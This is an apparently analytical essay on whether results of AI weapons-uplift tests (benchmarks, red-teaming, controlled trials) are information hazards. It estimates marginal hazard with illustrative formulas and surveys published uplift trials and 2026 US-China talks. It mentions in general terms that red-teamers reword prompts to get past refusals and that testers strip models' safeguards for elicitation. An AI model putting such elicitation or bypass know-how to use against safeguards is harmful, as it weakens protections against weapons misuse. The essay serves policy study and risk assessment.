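# Is the information hazard of AI weapons-uplift test results overstated?

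## What an uplift test produces and why states might exchange the results

An uplift test measures how much better people perform tasks relevant to biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons when they use an AI model than when they use other tools, such as internet search. This improvement is called uplift. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found therefore gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look.

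Many AI developers have committed to testing their models for biological risks, according to *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Developers publish some of their results but often withhold the rest on the ground that it would help people who want to cause harm. Withholding results would become a problem between governments if states agreed to prohibit AI help with weapons, since each state would want evidence about the others' models.

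### The three kinds of test

Suppose a government worries about clock repair, and wants to know whether an AI model would let an untrained person fix a broken clock.

The testers could begin with a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. For example, they might ask the model 200 questions about clocks and find that it answers 150 correctly. The test is cheap to run, and anyone who has the questions can repeat it. But no person takes part, so the score measures the model's knowledge, not whether a beginner could use the answers.

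In a red-team exercise, people play the adversary. For example, five clockmakers might spend a week trying to get useful repair advice out of the model, rewording their requests when it refuses and judging the advice they receive. They may find things that a fixed list of questions would miss. Their findings depend a good deal on who they are and how hard they try, and clockmakers don't represent beginners well.

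A controlled trial measures uplift directly. The testers recruit 100 people who have never opened a clock and split them at random into two groups of 50. One group may use only the internet, and the other may also use the model. After a week, 10 people without the model and 20 people with it have a working clock. The success rate rises from a baseline of 20 per cent to 40 per cent, so the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a doubling. The estimate is imprecise because the groups are small, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 38 points.

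Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set a harmless proxy task that needs the same skills and use the results to draw conclusions about the dangerous one. Strictly speaking, only a controlled trial measures uplift, but testers use benchmarks and red-team exercises as substitutes, and "uplift test" refers to all three.

### The four parts of a test file

Whoever runs such a test ends up with a file of material, which falls into four parts.

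The headline score is the summary result, such as 40 per cent against 20 per cent, 150 questions out of 200, or a risk level of "medium" or "high".

The study design consists of the tasks, the participants, the grading rubric, the analysis plan and the threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route and with what help from AI. For the clock trial, the design would include which clock the testers chose, how long participants had to repair it, and whether a clock that runs ten minutes slow counts as repaired.

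Elicitation details describe how testers brought out the model's full capability. An unmodified model may refuse to discuss clocks, or do badly because it cannot look anything up. Testers might give it a search tool, train it further on repair manuals, or remove its refusals. If they try nothing of this kind, a low score proves little, because a determined user might do so later.

A failure case is a record of a safeguard failing, or of the model or a participant going wrong at an identifiable step. It might give the exact rewording that got a clockmaker past the model's refusal, or note that the model confused two springs and that eleven beginners got stuck at that step.

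Sharing any of this poses an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 term for a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An attention hazard is an information hazard that draws notice to a dangerous possibility without supplying new technical content. News that a model doubles beginners' success at some dangerous task contains no instructions, but it might prompt someone who had never considered the task to attempt it.

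### Why a ban would create a demand for results

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Two states might agree to a ban under which each promises that no developer on its territory will offer a model that gives substantial help towards such weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but compliance with this promise depends on how a model behaves when given the right tasks. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and alter it, the other state can run its own tests. If the model is commercial, the other state can buy access to the version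 with safeguards, but it will not learn what the model can do without them, or what the developer has not yet released. Test results from the developer or its government are the obvious evidence on those questions.

A score alone would not satisfy the other state for long. A finding of no uplift could mean that the model is safe, but it could equally mean that the tasks were badly chosen, there were too few participants, or the testers put too little effort into elicitation. To rule out these flaws, the other state needs the study design and elicitation details, which are harder to get than a score.

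Giving a file to a rival government also differs from publishing it. Publication reaches everyone, including individuals and small groups with no laboratory or intelligence service, and cannot be undone. Sharing the file reaches one government, which is usually well informed and so should learn less from it than a lone novice would. That government may also have its own reasons to keep the file secret. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing holds that neither China nor the United States would benefit if small groups or individuals gained capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories. But a government can do more with what it learns. It could exploit a weak safeguard before the developer repairs it, or pass commercial secrets to its own companies. The file could also be stolen from it.

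### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have announced no such ban, and their official talks on AI have only recently resumed. The previous meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say this was because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Two years after that meeting, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, a decision that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called significant.

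Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026 and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the AI talks held during that month's trade consultations as the first under that mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The atmosphere was poor, because less than two weeks earlier three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, an accusation China denied (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

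Later that week Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, with the next meeting by November. They also agreed to a channel for reporting incidents, though Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

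Testing came up in the plans for November, at least on the American side. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That covers testing methods but does not mention results. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected the two sides to work on a shared grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and bringing more countries into the discussion.

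It is unclear whether the November round took place. By 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for it. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke afterwards of "minimum guardrails" but said that the two had not discussed a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece of 24 November, described the round as still due that month.

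Outside government, MacCarthy and Schonander come closest to proposing an exchange of results. They want the two sides to share testing protocols, red-teaming methods and their "evaluations" of specific risks, including the risk that AI could make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to create. They do not say whether the two sides would share scores. They also reject any bargain in which one side acts because the other does, which rules out the kind of agreement that would need verification.

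Other specialists are similarly modest. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, written before the September summit, the former US diplomat Kimmel asked thirteen experts to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats ranked near the top on the two measures combined. But the former US officials among the experts gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue, and this was not one of them. Kimmel suggests beginning with low-cost information sharing. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings Institution discussion in October, the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now,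 partly because the necessary data is lacking.

None of these proposals asks governments to exchange uplift test results as evidence that each is keeping a promise.

### The cautious position

The Frontier Model Forum's brief is the fullest statement of the case for withholding. It is based on expert discussions that the Forum held and covers only biology, and the Forum calls it preliminary. Its main rule is that information should go to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard.

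The Forum sorts information into three tiers. The public tier holds roughly what a research paper would contain. The tier for trusted networks is open to relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. The list does not mention rival governments. The private tier is for those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, chiefly its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies. Arranged by the four parts of a test file, the recommendations come out like this:

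| Part of the file | Public | Trusted networks | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline scores | Accuracy, general risk level, human baseline | Detailed interpretation of results | |
| Study design | Research question, type of test, participants' background, method of analysis, limitations, harmless example tasks | Full threat models, in-depth methods | Most of the detail on the gravest threats; private question sets |
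| Elicitation details | Possibly the hours spent and general principles | Methods such as added tools or further training | Data used to train the model for biology benchmarks |
| Failure cases | | The fact that a model is exploitable, without the model or method | The specific model and method, at least until repair or a set delay |

The Forum would publish the methods of a public benchmark in full, but would share the in-depth methods of controlled uplift trials only within trusted networks or keep them private.

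The Forum marks eight of its eighteen categories of information to show that the right tier may depend on the result. For instance, naming the tested model is ordinarily good practice, but the Forum would withhold the name if the test had exposed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A worrying result can make an otherwise harmless detail useful to an attacker. If a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level.

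### The sceptical position

Some of the opposition came from within the Frontier Model Forum's own discussions, where many experts argued for publishing elicitation methods. The Forum kept these methods out of the public tier because there wasn't enough consensus. Some experts also wanted more openness in every category when a developer's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) rests on the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They reasoned that test results contain less to misuse if the testers found no dangerous ability, and that outsiders need the details to judge whether the claim is true. Under a ban, each state would be making this sort of claim about its models.

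A more general sceptical argument is based on marginal hazard, the extra harm expected from a disclosure given what its readers could already do. Hostile readers already have the scientific literature, search engines and open-weight models, and hostile governments also have laboratories and spies. On this view, anyone who wants to withhold an item should be able to say, at least by category, what such readers would gain from it. The Forum's rule instead puts a heavy burden on those who want to disclose it, since hardly anyone can show that a true statement will never help an attacker.

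Sceptics can also argue that the motives for secrecy are mixed. The Forum cites proprietary concerns as well as misuse when it recommends keeping training data private, and it accepts that some test methods are too commercially valuable to release. A company may be entitled to protect its trade secrets, but that is a separate reason for secrecy from the weapons hazard. And if less is disclosed as results get worse, a state checking on a ban would learn least when its rival's model was most dangerous.

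Defenders of caution can answer that publishing a harmful result is a worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because a developer can release a withheld result later but cannot recall a published one. They can add that a detail of little use to an attacker with today's models may be more useful with a later one.

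## How a disclosure could lead to harm, and how to estimate the added risk

Both cautious people and sceptics accept that something in a test file could help an attacker. Much of their disagreement is about how likely that is and how much it would help. Since test results cause harm only if someone acts on them, it makes sense to list what has to happen between a disclosure and an attack, and to put a rough probability on each step.

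### From a test file to an attack

The content of a disclosed item causes harm only if five conditions hold: someone is trying to build a weapon, they obtain the item, they did not already have it or something equivalent, they are able to use it, and using it makes them more likely to succeed.

The chance of an attempt is low for almost any audience, and an attacker can usually get whatever is published. Most of the argument is about the other three conditions.

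Sceptics put most weight on whether the information is new. *Propaganda or Science*, a forum essay criticising the evidence for restricting open-weight models, sets out a "Principle of Substitution": a model adds to the danger only if it provides information that people could not easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. The same principle applies to a page from a test file. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) call the risk a model adds to that from existing tools "marginal risk". Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, hold that information is highly hazardous only if it adds a significant capacity for harm to what is already widely available.

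But it is not obvious what should count as already available. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accept that a publication matters less if attackers would have discovered the information themselves or got it from one another. They reject the excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing, or that the existing literature already contains most of it. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

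If every developer reasons that its own file adds little to what others have released, many small additions can together reveal a great deal. A reasonable compromise is to take into account what is already public when estimating the added risk, but to judge a disclosure rule by everything it would release rather than file by file. Published information cannot be recalled, and withholding another copy protects no one, but an agreement between states would cover many files, so their combined effect matters.

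People who are better able to use a piece of information are usually less likely to find it new, because they could have worked most of it out themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but could not have made it. Suppose an item is new to 95 per cent of novices, of whom 2 per cent can use it, and new to 5 per cent of experts, of whom 95 per cent can use it. It then helps about 2 per cent of the novices and 5 per cent of the experts. If it is new to 60 per cent of people with intermediate skill, and half of those can use it, it helps 30 per cent of that group.

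Even new and usable information may not remove the obstacle holding an attacker back, a condition that *Propaganda or Science* calls the "Blocker Principle". In the clock repair example, suppose a beginner has an 80 per cent chance of finding the right instructions, a 5 per cent chance of getting a rare part, and a 25 per cent chance of fitting it properly. The overall chance of success is 1 per cent. Perfect instructions would raise it only to 1.25 per cent, but a reliable supplier of the part would raise it to 20 per cent.

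Weapons projects have a similar structure. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into six stages, some of which depend mainly on information and others on materials, hands-on skill or getting past controls. Large gains at the informational stages may hardly change the outcome while the other stages remain difficult. They also warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are lowering the practical barriers, so an item that is useless today may become useful.

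Lewis and colleagues compare such information to pieces of a puzzle. The hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish, and any piece becomes more dangerous as more of the others are found.

### The marginal-hazard formula

Multiplying the five probabilities gives the added chance of a successful attack that comes from an item's content. A disclosure can also do harm without any useful content, by prompting attempts that would not otherwise have happened. That effect is the number of extra attempts times the chance that they succeed with the means already available. Adding the two terms and multiplying by the harm of a successful attack gives the marginal hazard:

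marginal hazard = (attempt × obtained × new × usable × added success + extra attempts × existing success) × harm, summed over audiences

Each probability in the content term is conditional on the earlier links holding. For example, "usable" is the chance that a person can do something with the item, given that it is new to them.

This is ordinary risk analysis applied to a disclosure. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the chance that the whole chain of events succeeds, and the harm. Their companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), separates "efficacy uplift", a higher chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. The content term corresponds to efficacy uplift and the attention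 term to volume uplift.

Averaging over all readers instead of treating audiences separately can give badly wrong answers. In a group with equal numbers of the novices and experts described above, the item is new to 50 per cent of readers, and the average ability to use it is about 49 per cent. Multiplying these figures suggests that the item helps 24 per cent of readers. The true figure is about 3 per cent, because most of the people who could use the item already know it.

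### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They compare a published headline score with a published elicitation method, for one audience over one year.

| Link | Headline score | Elicitation method |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts an attack | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| They obtain the item | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| It is new to them | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| They can use it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Added chance of success | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
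| Content term, before harm | 2.25 in 100 million | 2.7 in 100,000 |

On these assumptions, the content of the elicitation method is 1,200 times as dangerous as the content of the score, because the method is twelve times as likely to be new to an attacker and adds a hundred times as much to the attacker's chance of success.

Now suppose that news of the score raises the chance of an attempt by 0.001, from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and that an attacker using existing means has a 0.01 chance of success. The attention term is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. That is more than 400 times the score's content term, so on these figures nearly all of the score's added risk comes from attention. It is also over a third of the elicitation method's content term.

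Without any disclosure, the risk is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The score's content raises that risk by about 0.02 per cent, the attention the score attracts by 10 per cent, and the content of the elicitation method by 27 per cent. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the three effects add about 0.02, 10 and 27 expected deaths a year. The method might also attract attention, which would make its total higher.

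The result for the score depends almost entirely on the assumed rise in attempts. If the score raised the chance of an attempt by only 2 in a million, attention and content would each add about the same tiny amount of risk.

### How far to trust such numbers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how uncertain even a careful estimate can be. His six-parameter model covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. He supposes that AI systems make an extra 10 per cent of science graduates able to do the necessary laboratory work and also help with planning. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent a year. But his 90 per cent ranges overlap, running from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before the change and from 0.15 to 13 per cent after it. Six subject experts and five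 forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1 per cent before and 0.6 per cent after.

Righetti also lets AI affect the number of attempts. Among science graduates, the share who would try in a given year doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, while the share able to do the laboratory work rises about elevenfold. Ability therefore matters more than attention in his model. The reverse is true for the headline score, because a score gives almost no practical help, while a capable AI model gives it to anyone who gets the model to cooperate.

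His estimates concern the release of a model. An estimate for the release of a test file would need further guesses about who reads it and what they learn, and those guesses would be hard to check. Anterola and colleagues point out that analysts of cyberattacks can correct a bad estimate against incident records, but in biology analysts have never observed how often sophisticated attacks happen, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. The estimates are structured expert opinion, so Murray and colleagues recommend ranges over single values.

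Comparisons between disclosures are more reliable than absolute risk estimates. The chance of an attempt, the chance of obtaining the item and the chance of being able to use it are the same in both columns of the worked example, so errors in them cancel out. The estimates for the elicitation method and the score differ in only four numbers. If each of these were wrong by a factor of three in the direction that narrows the gap, the method's content would still be about 15 times as dangerous as the score.

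Anterola and colleagues note that attackers can often get past an obstacle by more than one route, so a model that assumes a single route underestimates their chance of success. Their existing chance of success may therefore be higher than it looks, which increases the attention term. But disclosing one more route adds less risk when others already exist, which reduces the content term.

Lewis and colleagues agree with the defenders of caution that uncertainty about a hazard should usually lead to more care. They add that this makes information that clarifies the size of a hazard very valuable. An uplift test result can provide that information, so uncertainty is a reason both to share the result with somebody who can act on it and to keep it from attackers.

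### Attention and the al-Qaeda memo

Bostrom (2011) argues in *Information Hazards* that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and has to search among them, so drawing attention to a particularly effective one shortens the search. A fact that is already public, and so fails the substitution test completely, can therefore still create an attention hazard.

Bostrom contrasts this with two hazards that belong in the content term. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable developer could fill in, and sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to create one. A detailed elicitation method would be mainly a data hazard, while a headline score is closer to an idea hazard because it shows that a model can help but not how.

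He also describes an evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation has an effect that dry prose would not. A dramatic press release might therefore do more harm than a table containing the same score. He warns that clumsy concealment can backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His list also includes risks to competitive position and intellectual property, which are unrelated to weapons.

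Bostrom does not try to estimate how common or serious any of these harms are. A developer who calls a score an attention hazard has named a way it could lead to harm, but still needs to say how likely that harm is.

The best-known evidence is a message of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. A journalist found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. In the message, which René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by frequently warning how easy they were to make. The Long War Journal (2005) reports that al-Qaeda's ruling council approved a chemical and biological weapons project on 7 May, with a starting budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Lewis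 and colleagues cite this as a case where American concern about bioterrorism prompted a terrorist programme.

The warnings may not have been the only cause. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Pita and Gunaratna report that al-Qaeda's structure, formalised in the early 1990s, included a committee for such weapons. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, adds that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. Al-Zawahiri may also have cited the enemy's fear of these weapons to win support for the project. Most plausibly, al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction, and Western warnings directed its attention to biological and chemical ones, much as Bostrom's account of the search would predict.

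The memo is decent evidence that the attention term can be greater than zero, but we can learn very little from it about the term's size. The warnings reached a worldwide audience, and there is no count of the hostile people who heard them and did nothing. We also can't tell from one message whether al-Qaeda would have reached the same idea a year or two later without the warnings.

The case also gives some evidence about the existing chance of success. Pita and Gunaratna describe a poorly funded project whose first scientist failed to obtain the material he needed. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and his successor had to leave the laboratory when the US-led invasion of Afghanistan began in October 2001. In Harmouch's more alarming account, the group did obtain biological material and only the invasion stopped the work. Either way, the extra attempt did not lead to a biological attack.

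The message that drew al-Zawahiri's attention was a public and often repeated claim that the weapons were easy to make. A press release announcing that a model doubles beginners' success would resemble that claim quite closely, but a figure in a confidential file would not.

Groups like al-Qaeda also need no further prompting. Harmouch lists several al-Qaeda publications from 2022 and 2023 that urge followers to acquire weapons of mass destruction. A new score might still attract people who have never considered acquiring such weapons, but they are probably less capable than a committed organisation. If their existing chance of success is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the attention term in the worked example falls to 1 in a million. But better AI models could raise that chance, so the attention term may grow over time even if the disclosures stay the same.

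### When disclosure helps defenders

The formula includes only what attackers gain. Shevlane and Dafoe also weigh what defenders gain, which depends mostly on whether a good defence exists and how quickly it can spread. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Publishing nuclear engineering research in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone defend against them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

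Even a small improvement in defence can outweigh the attention effect. Suppose that AI developers and laboratory suppliers in the worked example respond to the published score by tightening their controls, and that the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 0.01 to 0.009. Although the chance of an attempt has risen to 0.011, the chance of a successful attack falls from 10 in 100,000 before publication to 9.9 in 100,000.

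Secrecy can also weaken defence. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new type of toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement, because existing antitoxins seemed not to work against it. As a result, fewer groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the concern was exaggerated.

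### Sharing a file with one state

In a confidential exchange, terrorists and other outsiders benefit only if the file leaks, so both terms of the formula are multiplied by the chance of a leak. If that chance is 5 per cent, as an illustration, the content term for the elicitation method falls from 2.7 in 100,000 to 1.35 in a million, and the attention term for the score from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 million. These figures may be slightly too low, because a leaked file might attract more notice than a published one if, as Bostrom thinks, secrets have a special allure.

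The risk that the receiving state uses the file in its own weapons programme needs a separate calculation, since the state has the file whether or not it leaks. Such use is plausible, since *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes a long record of state-run biological weapons research, including a Soviet programme that applied advanced science to make its weapons more harmful. Lewis and colleagues note that the same information can be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a terrorist who lacks the means to use it. Righetti likewise leaves misuse by states out of his model because it requires its own analysis.

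Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the receiving state has such a programme, and that it is certain to obtain the elicitation method. Its scientists are well informed, so the chance that the method is new to them is 0.05, but the chance that they could use it is 0.9. If the method adds 0.001 to their chance of success, the content term is 4.5 in a million, more than three times the figure for leaks. Better protection against leaks would not reduce it. The attention term is close to zero, because a government negotiating a ban on AI help with weapons already knows that such help is possible.

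## What headline scores add to public knowledge

The worked example assumed that a headline score would be new to only 5 per cent of attackers and would give them almost no practical help. Researchers and AI companies have published enough scores to check both assumptions, at least for biology, the subject of most public trials.

### Trials with novices

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and split them at random into two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet. The 77 in the second could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five harmless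 tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected models to help substantially, predicting success rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without.

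Other measures from the same trial are more favourable to the models. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached the step. After seeing the results, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have slightly lowered people's chances or more than doubled them.

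Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. A null result is about 95 per cent likely if there is no effect and 64 per cent likely if the odds double, so a reader who had thought the two equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a 40 per cent chance. If the alternative was a tripling, the figure falls to 22 per cent. The trial is therefore decent evidence against very large uplift from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models are better and more skilled users might have got more out of the old ones.

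Earlier studies were smaller or less like laboratory work. In 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten novices a routine laboratory task. Those with a model did slightly better, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. In 2024 the research institute RAND had small teams write attack plans with and without a model and found no significant difference in quality. That year OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with the internet alone, using 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect was not statistically significant.

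Results for work at a computer are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and just over 17 per cent with models, or roughly three and a half times as high.

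On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on solving laboratory problems, novices with AI models scored 27.7 per cent and novices without them scored 5.1 per cent. Expert virologists scored 22.2 per cent, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' relative ability.

Models made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, where the internet group scored 58.2 per cent and the model group 53.4 per cent. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task depended on, and they suspect that this removed most of what a model could add. The substitution principle would predict this result, but the evidence is only suggestive because the researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake and the models sometimes refused to help.

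The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from these two trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That fits the earlier picture of information as only one link in the chain of an attack. Neither trial measured uplift for a whole attack.

### Trials with experts

The newest expert trials appear in system cards, where developers describe their tests of new models. For Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. The methods were already in the scientific literature. Graders then counted the critical failures in each procedure, out of a possible 18. Any one of these errors would ruin the whole procedure.

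The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six others had only the internet and did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group, and no one in any of the three groups wrote a complete procedure.

In a previous trial, biologists using the still older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than those using its successor. The groups were small, and the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the difference may be due more to the trials than to the models. Ranking the three models by these scores could easily give the wrong order.

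Later cards report larger gains, though partly from harmless exercises. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that Anthropic paired six biologists with specialists in using AI models and asked each pair to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. In 16 hours, the pairs did work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In another exercise, five teams of three planned hypothetical biological attacks. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also found significant uplift among seven chemists with the model compared with three who had only the internet, which is a very small baseline.

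The September results for Claude Mythos 5.1 were similar. Anthropic asked biology experts to rate the model's help with a weapons scenario from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. In a repeat of the crop exercise, specialists did slightly better than generalists, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November. Its card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that graders estimated participants' work on a different pair of research exercises would have taken 15 working days without the model. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. The 15-day figure can't be meaningfully compared with the 72.5 days reported in June because the tasks were different, but someone who saw only those two headline figures might conclude that Anthropic's newer model was less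 useful than its older one.

### What a small group could do with these numbers

Sceptics are wrong if they mean that nobody learns anything new from a score. The Active Site result contradicted the specialists' forecasts, and few outsiders could have guessed it. The worked example assumed that a score is new to 5 per cent of attackers, which is therefore probably too low. If it were new to all of them, the score's content term would rise twentyfold, to 4.5 in 10 million. That is still only a sixtieth of the content term for the elicitation method, because a score hardly changes what an attacker can do. A group that reads the two percentages does not learn how any of the nine successful participants succeeded.

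A better argument for withholding scores is that they might help a group choose a model. The Active Site trial would help little with that choice, since participants could switch freely between three companies' models and the result combines them all. Scores from company cards do compare models, but they often barely differ. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview scored 0.57, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic updated the test before scoring Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new version. An attacker would probably start with the newest model that cooperates anyway, and general rankings of AI models are easy to find.

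Comparisons between open-weight models could be more useful to an attacker. Suppose two such models look equally capable on general tests, but a group's chance of success would be 1 per cent with one and 1.5 per cent with the other. A group that chooses at random has an average chance of 1.25 per cent. If it uses a published comparison to choose the better model, its chance rises by 0.25 percentage points, which is 25 times the gain from a score assumed in the worked example. But the group could also try both models, as Zhang and colleagues' participants did with several commercial ones, or run a public benchmark on each. The comparison would then do little more than save time. Even so, a table that ranks freely available models by weapons-relevant ability deserves more caution than a score for a single commercial model.

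The published trials give little support to another argument that defenders of secrecy can make, that a positive score confirms that a route to a weapon works. The trials rely on proxy tasks or on plans that nobody carried out, and in Anthropic's attack-planning exercise for Mythos 5 every plan had critical gaps. But if half the novices in a laboratory trial completed the core tasks, a small group could learn from the result that the practical work was within its reach, which is the sort of fact Bostrom calls an idea hazard. A developer with such a result would have a reasonable case for telling governments before telling the public.

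### What a rival state already has

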